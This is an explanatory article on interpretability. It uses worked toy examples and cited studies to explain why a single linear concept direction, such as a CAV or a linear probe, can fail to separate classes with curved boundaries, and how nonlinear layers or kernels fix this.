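# Why one linear concept direction can miss a curved class boundary

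## Learned features, concept directions and class boundaries

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what trained neural networks compute. One of its tools is the concept direction, a single vector in the space of a network's internal values that stands for a property people can name, such as "striped", "true" or "positive in tone". Researchers use concept directions to check whether a network has learned a property, to estimate how much the property matters for its outputs, and to change its behaviour. A single direction works well when a flat boundary separates the examples with the property from those without it. Sometimes, though, the examples with the property fill a disc, a band or several scattered patches, with other examples all around them. No flat boundary then separates the two groups, and one direction may describe the property badly or miss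 it altogether.

### Activations and feature space

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. It then passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training examples.

A toy network takes photographs of animals and outputs a score for "zebra". A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, so it is a point in a 10,000-dimensional input space. The layer just before the output has only two units, so every photograph yields two activations, h₁ and h₂, which we can plot as a point on a plane. That plane is the layer's feature space. Real layers have too many dimensions to draw, but the geometry is the same. For example, the last convolutional layer of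 ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, has 100,352 dimensions (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025, *FastCAV*).

Suppose further that the first unit of the toy network responds both to stripes and to the brightness of the photograph, and the second unit to brightness alone. Write s = 1 for a striped animal and s = 0 for a plain one, and let d be the brightness, from 0 (dark) to 10 (full sun). Then

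h₁ = s + d and h₂ = d.

A striped animal in a dim photograph with d = 2 has activations (3, 2), and a plain animal in a bright one with d = 7 has activations (7, 7). Neither unit alone detects stripes, since the plain animal has the higher activation on both. Together, the units separate the two groups, because plain animals all lie on the line h₁ = h₂ and striped animals all lie on the parallel line h₁ = h₂ + 1.

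### The linear score and its flat boundary

The simplest way to read a property from the activations is to compute a linear score, w·h + b. The list h contains the activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To compute w·h, multiply the matching entries and add the results. A linear classifier assigns the label "striped" when the score is positive and "plain" when it is negative. Its decision boundary, where the label changes, is the set of points with a score of zero.

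This boundary is always flat and perpendicular to w. Any two points p and q on it satisfy w·p = −b and w·q = −b. Subtracting one equation from the other gives w·(p − q) = 0, so the step between the points is perpendicular to w. Conversely, any step perpendicular to w that starts on the boundary stays on it. The boundary is therefore a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. Changing b shifts the boundary along w without turning it.

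For the toy network, w = (1, −1) and b = −½ give the score h₁ − h₂ − ½, which equals s − ½. Striped animals score +½ and plain ones −½ in any light. The boundary runs through (2.5, 2) and (7.5, 7). The step between these points is (5, 5), and (1, −1)·(5, 5) = 0, so w is perpendicular to the boundary. The two groups are linearly separable, which means one flat boundary divides them without error. Some pairs of groups are not linearly separable, because a linear score rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant along any straight line, and so cannot be high in the middle of a region and low all around it.

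A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from a network's activations. Training adjusts only the probe's weight vector w and bias b, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

### Measuring how well a direction sorts

Accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier gets right, and it is misleading when one class is rare. In a set of 1,000 photographs, 20 of striped animals and 980 of plain ones, a classifier that labels every photograph "plain" is 98% accurate but detects no striped animals. A probe that finds 16 of the 20 striped animals and wrongly flags 98 of the plain ones has a lower accuracy, 89.8%.

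Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracies on positives and negatives. The classifier that always outputs "plain" gets (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, and the probe gets (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%. However, balanced accuracy does not measure how often an alarm is correct, and only 16 of the probe's 114 alarms are.

AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the scores are informative but ordered in reverse. Because AUC compares one positive with one negative, a rare class does not distort it as it distorts accuracy. AUC also does not depend on the threshold b, so it measures the direction w alone, whereas balanced accuracy measures the direction and the threshold together.

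### How researchers obtain a concept activation vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV. To find a CAV for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped objects and a second set of random photographs. The striped set can be small; some of the paper's experiments used 30 images from a search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the trained network, records the activations at one layer and trains a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The CAV is the vector w that is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the concept examples.

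Schmalwasser and colleagues compute a concept direction without fitting a classifier. They average the activations of the concept images and subtract the average over all images, both concept and random. The resulting vector is parallel to the difference between the two group means. When both groups form round clouds of the same shape, it points in the same direction as the normal from Fisher's discriminant, a classical linear classifier. Finding it took up to 63.6 times less computation than fitting the usual classifier.

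Both recipes return a vector whether or not the concept lies along a direction. Some flat boundary always has the smallest error on the training examples, however large that error is, and the procedure returns its normal vector. Kim and colleagues noted that even a randomly chosen set of images will produce a CAV. They therefore refit the vector against many different random sets, typically 500 times, and discard the concept unless the downstream results are consistent. This screens out vectors that are only noise, but it doesn't test the shape of the class, because a classifier can fit a curved class badly in much the same way on every run.

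The error on the training images doesn't help much either. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted their vectors to 60 concept images and 60 random ones, and a flat boundary can usually separate so few points in so many dimensions however they are labelled. The classifier therefore has to be tested on new images. If it does poorly on those, the usual interpretation, which Schmalwasser and colleagues adopt from Kim and colleagues, is that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept. This interpretation depends on the assumption that a network that had learned the concept would have made it linearly separable.

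### Three jobs for one vector

Once researchers have a concept direction, they put it to three different uses.

One use of a concept direction w is to sort examples by the score w·h, which ranks them by how strongly they show the concept. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a concept activation vector (CAV) for "CEO". The top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector encoded suits and ties.

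Researchers can also use a concept direction to measure how a prediction depends on the concept. Sensitivity is the rate at which a class probability changes as an example's activations move along that direction. Kim and colleagues compute it as the dot product of the concept activation vector (CAV) and the gradient of the logit, the raw class score that the network converts into a probability. In the toy network, which has a single output, the logit and the probability always rise and fall together. The TCAV score (from "testing with CAVs") is the share of a class's examples with positive sensitivity. A score of 1 for stripes and zebras would mean that a small move in the "striped" direction raises the zebra logit for every zebra photograph.

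The third use is steering, which changes the network's behavior by adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the network runs.

A vector that does one of these jobs need not do the others, as the toy network shows. Let its zebra logit be h₁ + 2h₂ − 16, which equals s + 3d − 16. The logit depends heavily on brightness, perhaps because most of the network's training zebras were photographed in full sun, but stripes also raise it by 1 at equal brightness. The vector (1, −1) separates striped from plain animals perfectly. Yet moving the striped animal at (3, 2) one step along that vector, to (4, 1), lowers the logit from −9 to −10. Sensitivity along the vector is negative at every point of the plane, so the TCAV score is 0, which would suggest that stripes count against "zebra". The logit falls because the step adds two units of stripes, which raise it by 2, but removes one unit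 of brightness, which lowers it by 3.

The vector (1, 0) is the true difference between a striped and a plain animal in the same light. Sensitivity along it is positive everywhere, so the TCAV score is 1. But it separates striped from plain animals poorly, because projecting activations onto it gives s + d, which is mostly brightness. If brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups, the AUC is only about 0.60.

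According to *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), the weight vector of a linear classifier does not in general point along the signal, because it also has to cancel the other variation in the data, which the paper calls the distractor. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, accordingly give each concept two vectors, a representation vector that writes it into the activations and a probe vector that reads it out. A probe vector reads its concept without interference when it is perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other concepts. In the toy network, the representation vectors are (1, 0) for stripes and (1, 1) for brightness, and the probe vector for stripes is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1).

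The same split appears in trained networks. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added known properties to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared the activations with and without the property to find the true direction of change. On all three of their controlled datasets, using the image network VGG16, a linear classifier's weight vector separated the examples better than the difference of the group means did, but the difference of means was closer to the true direction.

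Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a family of vectors in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The family ranged from a discriminant that adjusts for the spread within each group to the plain difference of means. They matched the vectors for their side effects on unrelated text. The vectors that classified best reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, steering with the best classifier had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

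Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report a starker case in a model of 2 billion parameters. They asked it about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference-of-means vector separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 1.000, yet adding it to the activations made the model refuse less and fabricate more. For a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in formatting marks, one vector both detected the marks and, when added, removed them every time. The tests show that a vector can work for detection but fail for control, but they cover only two behaviours and use fairly easy questions, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

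### The linear representation hypothesis

The use of concept directions is based on the linear representation hypothesis. Its modest form holds that many of the concepts a network uses are directions in feature space (the most cautious versions say "some"), and its strong form holds that all of them are. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the distinction to a 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, in which Smith judges the modest form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. One well-documented concept that is not a direction is enough to refute the strong form, and the survey lists several candidates, including days of the week that lie on a circle. The modest form is safe to believe because no single case can refute it, but it is of limited practical use because it gives no assurance that the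 next concept someone wants to study is a direction.

The claim that a concept "is a direction" has more than one meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* distinguishes a version tied to probing from one tied to steering, and shows that the two can be reconciled by measuring angles in feature space with a special rule instead of the ordinary one. Garg and colleagues distinguish storing concepts in a network from reading them out. If at most k concepts are active at once, the number of units needed to store them grows roughly in proportion to k when any method of reading is allowed, but roughly with the square of k when the reading must be linear. A network could therefore store every concept as a direction even if no linear probe can recover some of them.

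Two papers offer explanations for why linear directions work as often as they do. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) prove in a simplified model of language that training to predict the next word pushes concepts into straight, parallel arrangements. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point instead to architecture. A language model computes its output scores linearly from its last layer, so any information it uses there must be linearly readable. To test this, they replaced the linear output of a small network trained on modular division with a nonlinear one. The network got about 95% of answers right. In runs that found no circular arrangement of the numbers, a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20% right, so it missed most of the information the network was using.

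Lee and colleagues note that the proof by Jiang and colleagues covers only the last layer, which feeds the output directly. The theorem by Saurez and colleagues extends to some connections between earlier layers, but it assumes that the concept can be decoded linearly. Earlier layers also feed nonlinear units, which can use a concept whose boundary is curved.

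## Which classes a single direction can separate

Suppose a layer has two units, with activations h₁ and h₂ between −1 and 1, and a large collection of texts is spread evenly over this square. The first activation rises with how positive a text sounds, the second with how formal it is. Texts close to neutral on both scales fill a disc around the centre of the square, say of radius 0.25. The rule h₁² + h₂² < 1/16 selects exactly these texts, so "neutral" is a well-defined concept, but no single direction in the plane separates them from the rest.

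How badly a linear probe fails on such a class depends on the criterion for success. The strictest criterion is perfect separation, and geometry determines whether that is possible.

### The convex-hull criterion

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around pins at the points. The hull consists of all weighted averages of the points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet, as stated in *On the combinatorics of the 2-class classification problem* (2017).

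One half of the proof takes a line of algebra. For a weighted average of two points p and q,

w·(λp + (1 − λ)q) + b = λ(w·p + b) + (1 − λ)(w·q + b),

so the score of an average is the average of the scores. If every positive example scores above zero, so does every point of the positive hull. If every negative example scores below zero, so does every point of the negative hull. A point in both hulls would need a score above and below zero at once.

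For the other half, *On the Separability of Stochastic Geometric Objects, with Applications* (2016) constructs the boundary. If p and q are the closest pair of points with one in each hull, the boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment pq, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher ones. If some point of p's hull lay on this boundary, a short step from p towards that point would stay inside the hull, because the hull is convex, and would end closer to q, contradicting the choice of p and q. The boundary therefore separates the two hulls, and p − q is a concept direction that separates the classes.

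The disc fails this test. The points (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) both lie outside it, and their midpoint is its centre, so any linear score that is negative at both points is also negative at the centre.

The criterion applies to one direction with one cut-off. *Generalization of an Upper Bound on the Number of Nodes* (2018) proves that two finite sets are linearly separable if and only if some projection onto a single dimension separates them. Definitions differ slightly when the hulls only touch. *Obstructing Classification via Projection* (2021) allows points on the boundary, so touching hulls still count as separable as long as their interiors do not overlap. The criterion above is the strict version, which allows no points on the boundary.

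Computing the hulls takes a very long time in many dimensions. Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, used the standard alternative, a linear program. A solver looks for any w and b that satisfy w·h + b ≥ 1 for every positive example and w·h + b ≤ −1 for every negative one. Any boundary that separates the classes can meet these conditions if its w and b are scaled up. If the solver proves that no such w and b exist, the classes are not linearly separable. Ordinary training can't prove this, because a classifier that still makes errors may just need more steps.

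Hajnal's results also show how much linear separability depends on sample size. Adding examples to a class can enlarge its convex hull but never shrink it, so the hulls of two separable classes may overlap once the sample grows. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and therefore a point in a 784-dimensional input space. All 45 pairs of digits were linearly separable in the 10,000 test images, but seven pairs, including 3 and 5, and 4 and 9, were not separable in the 60,000 training images.

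In d dimensions, any d + 1 points that do not all lie on one hyperplane are linearly separable however they are labelled. When two finite groups are not separable, some set of at most d + 2 of their points is already inseparable. In the plane, this set has at most four points, typically either one point inside a triangle of three points from the other class, as with the disc, or the endpoints of two crossing segments, one from each class. Schmalwasser and colleagues used 120 images for each concept, far fewer than d + 1 for their layer, so these images can hardly reveal a curved class.

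### When the class means coincide

Failing the hull test means only that some errors are unavoidable. The failure is more serious when the two classes have the same mean, as in the disc example, where the neutral texts and the remaining texts both have a mean of (0, 0).

Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that the class means are equal if and only if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. A loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise. It is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never more than the average of their losses. Most linear probes in use are trained with the logistic loss, the squared error or the hinge loss of support vector machines, all of which are convex.

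If two classes have the same mean, then for every linear predictor there is a constant whose average loss is at least as low. Replacing each example's score with the average score of its class does not raise the average loss, because the loss is convex. Since the predictor is linear, the average score of a class is the score at the class mean, so classes with equal means end up with the same constant score.

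Logistic regression makes the result concrete. It converts the score s = w·h + b into a probability P = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The gradient of the average loss with respect to w is the average of (P − y)h, where y is 1 for concept examples and 0 for the others. Start at w = 0 and choose b so that P equals c, the share of concept examples in the data. The gradient is then

c × (mean of all examples − mean of the concept examples).

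If the class means are equal, this gradient is zero. The loss is convex, so a zero gradient marks the minimum, and training ends with w = 0, which gives no direction. For the disc, c is 0.049 and b is about −2.96, so the fitted probe gives every text a 4.9% chance of being neutral. If the means differ, the gradient is not zero, and some small nonzero w improves the fit.

A real sample is never perfectly balanced, so a probe trained on the disc returns a small nonzero vector. Its direction is due to chance in the sampling, as is the direction of the difference between the group means. Refitting the vector many times, as Kim and colleagues do, should show that it is noise. But if the disc is shifted slightly, so that its centre is (0.1, 0), every fit in a large sample will point along h₁, and the vector will look reliable even though its AUC is only 0.55.

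The theorem does not extend to accuracy, because counting errors is not a convex loss. Each error counts as 1, however wrong the score is. For example, a single unit might have activations of −1, −1 and 2 on three concept examples and 0 on three other examples. The mean activation is 0 for both classes, so logistic regression returns a constant, which gets three of the six right. The rule "concept if the activation is below −½" gets five right. Ranking the examples by activation, with the lowest treated as most likely to be the concept, gives an AUC of 0.67.

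He, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a paper on concept erasure, the removal of a concept from a network's activations. When the class means are equal, some linear score may still rank examples better than chance. But a logistic probe trained to its optimum gives every example the same score, so its AUC on the training data is exactly 0.5. A probe at chance on its own training data is therefore evidence of equal means, which is a weaker finding than the absence of any informative direction.

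No linear direction ranks the texts inside the disc above the rest better than chance. Rotating the square by 180° about its centre maps the disc onto itself and the remaining texts onto themselves, but it reverses the order of every linear score. Any direction therefore has the same AUC as the opposite direction. The two AUCs always add up to 1, so both are 0.5.

### Bell-shaped classes

Classes in real data rarely have sharp edges. A common model treats each class as a Gaussian distribution, densest at its mean and less dense further out. The covariance matrix describes how widely the class spreads in each direction and how the activations vary together.

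Loog (2017), in *Supervised Classification*, describes the classifier that makes the fewest errors when the distributions are known, called the Bayes classifier. At each point, it chooses the class for which the share of examples times the density is larger. The best boundary runs where the two products are equal, or equivalently where their logarithms are. For a class with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the logarithm of the density is

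−½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μᵀΣ⁻¹h + a constant.

The first term contains all the squares and products of activations, and it depends on Σ but not on μ. When both classes have the same covariance matrix, subtracting one logarithm from the other cancels this term. The remaining terms are linear in h, so the best boundary is flat, and its normal is Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the means. When the covariance matrices differ, some squares or products remain, and the boundary is quadratic. In the plane it can be a circle, an ellipse, a parabola, a hyperbola or a pair of lines.

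A blurred version of the disc shows how much this can matter. Let both classes have their mean at (0, 0) and be equally common, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction for the concept and 1 for the other class. At distance r from the centre, the logarithm of the density ratio is

ln 4 − 1.5r².

This is zero at r = √(ln 4 / 1.5), or about 0.96, so the best boundary is a circle of that radius. It encloses 84.3% of the concept examples and leaves 63.0% of the others outside, for an accuracy of 73.6%. This is the highest accuracy any classifier can reach on these two overlapping clouds.

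A straight boundary's accuracy depends only on its distance t from the centre, not on its orientation. Accuracy is highest at t = √(ln 2 / 1.5), about 0.68. That line correctly classifies 91.3% of the concept examples but only 24.8% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 58.1%. Always guessing the same class would score 50%, so the best line achieves about a third of the possible improvement.

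Unequal spreads reduce a line's accuracy much less when the means are far apart. If the wider cloud is moved so that the means are 3 units apart, a line between them classifies 97.9% of examples correctly. The best boundary is still a circle, but it can add at most 2.1 percentage points. A single direction can therefore summarize the difference between two classes well even when the best boundary is curved.

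### The disc in numbers

The figures for the sharp-edged disc are all calculated from ratios of areas. The disc has an area of 0.196 in a square of area 4, so it contains 4.9% of the texts. A classifier that never labels a text "neutral" is therefore right 95.1% of the time.

No line does better than labelling every text non-neutral. A half-plane that reaches the disc contains at least 33.9% of the square (the smallest such piece is a triangle cut from a corner by a diagonal line). Neutral texts account for at most 4.9 of those percentage points, so labelling the piece "neutral" adds several times more errors than it removes.

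The line with the highest balanced accuracy is h₁ = 0.245, with everything to its left labelled "neutral". It classifies 99.8% of the neutral texts correctly and 39.7% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of about 69.8%. Only 7.9% of the texts labelled "neutral" are actually neutral.

The AUC along the same direction is 0.5, even though that result looks like partial success. The line's balanced accuracy benefits from excluding the right-hand part of the square, where no text is neutral. The far left has no neutral texts either, but the score ranks it as the most neutral region. Balanced accuracy does not reflect this ranking error because it evaluates a single cut-off.

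The orientation of the best line is equally uninformative. By symmetry, h₁ = −0.245, h₂ = 0.245 and h₂ = −0.245 do just as well, whereas the best diagonal line reaches only 67.9%. A disc is the same in every direction, so lines parallel to the axes do better only because the texts fill a square. If the texts filled a large circle around the disc instead, the best line in every orientation would do equally well.

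Even turning the line by 45° carries a penalty of less than two percentage points. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, found a similar insensitivity in a small two-dimensional example, where the classification loss stayed fairly low as the concept activation vector rotated through a considerable angle from its trained position. A classifier can work adequately even when the exact direction of its vector is poorly determined.

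### The same disc near an edge

The disc can be moved right until it touches the middle of the edge, with its centre at (0.75, 0), and then up into the corner, with its centre at (0.75, 0.75). Its shape and size do not change, but a line now separates the disc from the points outside it far better.

| Centre of the disc | Line | Balanced accuracy | AUC along the line's normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | h₁ = 0.245 | 69.8% | 0.50 |
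| (0.75, 0) | h₁ = 0.5 | at least 89.4% | 0.89 |
| (0.75, 0.75) | h₁ + h₂ = 1.146 | at least 97.8% | 0.99 |

The lines for the edge and the corner just touch the disc and keep all of it on one side. Slightly better lines exist, so those accuracies are lower bounds. In the corner, a line can also have higher plain accuracy than the constant answer. The line h₁ + h₂ = 1.355 classifies 97.3% of texts correctly, compared with 95.1% for never answering "neutral".

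The class has the same curvature in all three positions, so curvature can't explain the difference. The positions differ in how much other data lies on the far side of the disc. At the centre, many other texts lie beyond the disc in every direction, while in the corner there are almost none on its far side. As the disc moves from the centre to the edge, the AUC along h₁ rises linearly, by about 0.053 for every 0.1 that the disc moves.

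The hull criterion does not distinguish the three positions. It fails in all of them, because even in the corner a few other texts remain in the gaps between the disc and the edges, and their hull covers the disc. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a graded measure in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*. They take the half-space that contains the whole target class and the fewest examples of other classes. They divide the number of those other examples by the size of the target class and subtract the result from 1, so the score equals 1 only when the classes are linearly separable. The smallest possible number of other texts per neutral text is 11.7 when the disc is at the centre, 4.1 at the edge and 0.86 in the corner.

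Wei and colleagues also prove that this score stays the same under any affine map that keeps distinct points distinct. Rotating, shifting or stretching the feature space, or linearly embedding it in a larger one, therefore can't make the disc separable from its surroundings by a single direction. Only a nonlinear step, or a linear one that merges points, can change the score.

Whether a line can separate a class also depends on which comparison examples the analyst chooses. If the centred disc is compared only with texts for which h₁ is greater than 0.25, a vertical line separates the two groups perfectly. In Hajnal's training images of digits, 0, 1 and 6 were each linearly separable from every other single digit, but none of them was separable from the other nine digits together. For example, the hull of the zeros does not intersect the hull of any other single digit, but it intersects the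 hull of all the other digits combined. This result does not show that a line would do badly in practice, because the images are raw pixels rather than learned features, and one oddly written digit can be enough to prevent exact separability.

Walker uses the same effect by building vectors only between pairs of distinct concepts, which makes linear separability a safer assumption. But each vector then describes only the contrast between its two concepts, so a vector from "formal" to "neutral" might not distinguish neutral texts from informal ones.

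In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of surroundings in trained networks. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. In one type, each unit is a ReLU unit, which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is active on exactly one side of a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a unit can separate a concept only if a version of the hull criterion holds.

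They trained these autoencoders on clusters of points in the plane and measured how well units matched each cluster with an F1 score, which is high only if a unit detects most of the concept examples and has few false positives. For a cluster at the periphery, one unit reached a perfect score of 1. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single unit scored 0.405, while seven units required to be active together scored 0.887. A cluster can need several units even when a single direction could separate it, if no unit has learned the right boundary. This happened in one setting to the peripheral cluster, which scored 0.475 with one unit and 0.996 with three.

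### Bands and XOR patterns

Other shapes fail for related reasons, though the consequences can differ. Texts that are neutral in tone, whatever their formality, fill a vertical band, −0.25 < h₁ < 0.25, which contains 25% of the square. Never answering "neutral in tone" is 75% accurate, and no line improves on that, because on every horizontal slice of the square, a half-plane that reaches the band covers a longer stretch outside the band than inside it. The line h₁ = 0.25 gives the best balanced accuracy, which is also 75%. Every direction has an AUC of 0.5, by the same rotation argument as for the disc.

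The direction (1, 0) can still identify the band without error if we use two cut-offs on h₁, at −0.25 and 0.25. A single threshold fails because a higher h₁ does not always mean more of the concept. A logistic probe will not find this direction because the class means coincide, but an analyst who plotted the texts along h₁ would see the band immediately. For the disc, the same two cut-offs raise balanced accuracy from 69.8% to 89.4%, but some errors remain because the strip between them contains 21.1% of the other texts as well as the whole disc.

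In XOR, short for "exclusive or", a concept is present when exactly one of two conditions holds. Here the conditions are that h₁ is positive and that h₂ is positive, so the concept fills the top-left and bottom-right quarters of the square, which contain half of all the texts. Neither activation predicts the concept on its own, and any vertical or horizontal line has an accuracy of exactly 50%. The best line, h₂ − h₁ = 2/3, cuts off the top-left corner, which contains 38.9% of the concept examples and 5.6% of the others, for an accuracy of 66.7%. The class means again coincide, and every direction has an AUC of 0.5.

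With only four texts, one in each corner of the square, a line can classify at most three correctly. It can't separate all four because the diagonal between the two concept examples crosses the diagonal between the other two.

XOR is also harder than the disc because we have to cut both classes into pieces before lines can separate them. With the disc, we can cut up only the surroundings, and a line separates each piece from the whole disc. In XOR, the concept examples (−0.2, 1) and (1, −0.2) have their midpoint at (0.4, 0.4), among the texts without the concept, so the concept class can't stay whole. The other class can't either, because some pairs of texts without the concept have their midpoint among the concept examples. *Generalization of an Upper Bound on the Number of Nodes* uses the term "convexly inseparable" for pairs of sets in which both must be divided.

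Zhang and colleagues prove that a group of ReLU units that must all be active at once can isolate a concept only if the concept's hull contains no other examples. The disc and the band meet this condition, but XOR does not, so no number of flat boundaries combined in this way will isolate it.

### Adding squared coordinates

All these failures depend on the coordinates available to the probe. Give it h₁² and h₂² alongside h₁ and h₂, and the score

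1/16 − h₁² − h₂²

is positive inside the disc and negative outside it. The score is curved in the original activations but linear in the new coordinates, so a flat boundary now separates the classes and the AUC is 1.

We can picture this by plotting h₁² + h₂² as a height above the square. The texts then lie on a bowl, with the neutral ones at the bottom, and a horizontal plane at height 1/16 divides them from the rest. The points (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), which blocked separation before, both rise to a height of 0.25. Their midpoint is therefore also at 0.25, while the centre of the disc stays at 0. The class means, which used to coincide, now differ in height. The average is 0.031 for the neutral texts and 0.699 for the others, so even the difference between the means contains a strong signal.

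The band needs only h₁², with the score 1/16 − h₁². For the Gaussian clouds, the squares give the best boundary exactly, because the logarithm of the density ratio is ln 4 − 1.5(h₁² + h₂²). Adding squares does not help with XOR, because the points (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) all have the same squares. The product h₁h₂ separates the classes, because it is negative exactly when one activation is positive and the other negative.

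Here the analyst added the extra coordinates by hand. A network's hidden units can compute coordinates that serve the same purpose, so a concept with a curved boundary in one layer may be linearly separable in the next.

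## How network layers turn a curved boundary into a flat one

Whether a boundary is flat depends on the features used to plot it, as the squared coordinates showed. "Linearly separable" therefore means linearly separable in a given set of features. Each layer of a network computes new features, so a linear probe can fail on a concept at one layer and succeed at the next.

### A disc from eight ReLU units

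Suppose the two activations for tone and formality feed into another layer of eight ReLU units with no bias. Their weight vectors all have length 1 and point in directions 45° apart, starting with the h₁ axis. A unit with weight vector u outputs u·h if that is positive and zero otherwise. For a text at (0.5, 0), the unit that points along h₁ outputs 0.5, its two neighbours output 0.354 each, and the other five output zero.

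Now add up the eight outputs. Each unit has a partner that points the opposite way, and together the two always contribute |u·h|. The sum is therefore

S = |h₁| + |h₂| + |h₁ + h₂|/√2 + |h₁ − h₂|/√2.

S grows in proportion to the text's distance r from the centre, at almost the same rate in every direction. The rate is lowest along the eight weight vectors, where S = 2.414r, and highest halfway between neighbouring vectors, where S = 2.613r. The points where S < 0.63 form a regular octagon whose edge lies between 0.241 and 0.261 from the centre, so it nearly coincides with the disc of radius 0.25.

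In the eight-dimensional feature space of the new layer, S is the dot product of the activations with (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Texts with low values along this one direction are classified as "neutral". A cut-off of 0.63 classifies 99.8% of texts correctly and gives a balanced accuracy of 98.4%, compared with 69.8% for the best line in the original plane. The AUC rises from 0.5 to more than 0.999. The remaining errors lie in the gaps between the circle and the octagon, which would shrink with more units. Sixteen evenly spaced units give a 16-sided polygon whose distance from the centre varies by only 2%.

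S separates the classes only because each unit clips negative values to zero. Without clipping, the eight weight vectors would cancel and S would be zero for every text. Clipping makes the points (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) activate different units, so their activations no longer average to those of the centre. The midpoint of their activations has S = 1.21, while the text at the centre has S = 0. The class means also no longer coincide, since S averages 0.42 for neutral texts and 2.02 for the others. The difference between the means lies within about 2° of the line through (1, …, 1), so even the simplest method for finding a concept direction would find it.

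The same eight units also flatten the boundaries of the band and the XOR pattern. For the band, the two units that point along the h₁ axis add up to |h₁|, and a cut-off at 0.25 separates the classes exactly. For XOR, the two units on the h₁ = h₂ diagonal get weight −1 and the two on the other diagonal get weight +1. The score is then proportional to |h₁ − h₂| − |h₁ + h₂|, which is positive exactly when h₁ and h₂ have opposite signs.

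This layer does not flatten every curved boundary. If the disc's centre moves to (0.5, 0), the disc contains the text at (0.5, 0) but not the texts at (0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0). Because the units have no bias, moving a text straight out from the origin multiplies all eight outputs by the same factor. The three texts stay in order along a straight line in the new feature space, so no flat boundary can separate the middle one from the other two. Units with biases can remove this limitation because they can switch on at lines that do not pass through the origin. Whether a layer makes a concept linear therefore depends on which features it computes, as well as how many.

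Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, observed networks forming boundaries from straight pieces in this way. Their networks had three hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 ReLU units each, and the data included two interlocking crescents and a set of concentric classes. Each unit in the first layer cuts the plane along a line, and later layers cut the resulting regions again. During training, the straight pieces formed boundaries that closely followed the curved classes.

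### Kernels

An analyst can also choose new features in advance, such as squares and products of the activations, but the large number of them makes this difficult. There are d(d + 1)/2 squares and pairwise products of d activations, or about five billion for the 100,352 dimensions of ResNet50's last convolutional layer.

The kernel trick, which Loog describes, avoids listing them. For many linear classifiers, the best weight vector is a weighted sum of the training examples, so the score of a new example depends only on its dot products with them. A kernel is a function k(z, h) that returns the dot product of two examples after the transformation, without carrying the transformation out. For two activations,

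(z₁h₁ + z₂h₂)² = z₁²h₁² + 2z₁z₂h₁h₂ + z₂²h₂²,

which is the dot product of (z₁², √2 z₁z₂, z₂²) and (h₁², √2 h₁h₂, h₂²). Squaring one ordinary dot product thus does the work of all the squares and products together. For the disc, two reference points are enough: k((1, 0), h) + k((0, 1), h) = h₁² + h₂², and a cut-off at 1/16 separates the classes.

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − h‖²/σ²), measures how close two examples are and corresponds to infinitely many features. In the space of those features, a flat boundary can separate any finite set of distinct points by class, however they are labeled, so a perfect fit to the training examples is no evidence about the concept.

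Kernels and hidden layers both make curved classes linearly separable, but only the hidden layers are part of the network being studied. A kernel classifier that finds the disc in the plane of h₁ and h₂ shows that the information is present there, but the classifier supplied the squared terms. If a linear probe finds the disc in the eight-unit layer, the network has already computed features that make it linearly separable, and any later unit can use the concept by taking a weighted sum.

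### Cover's theorem

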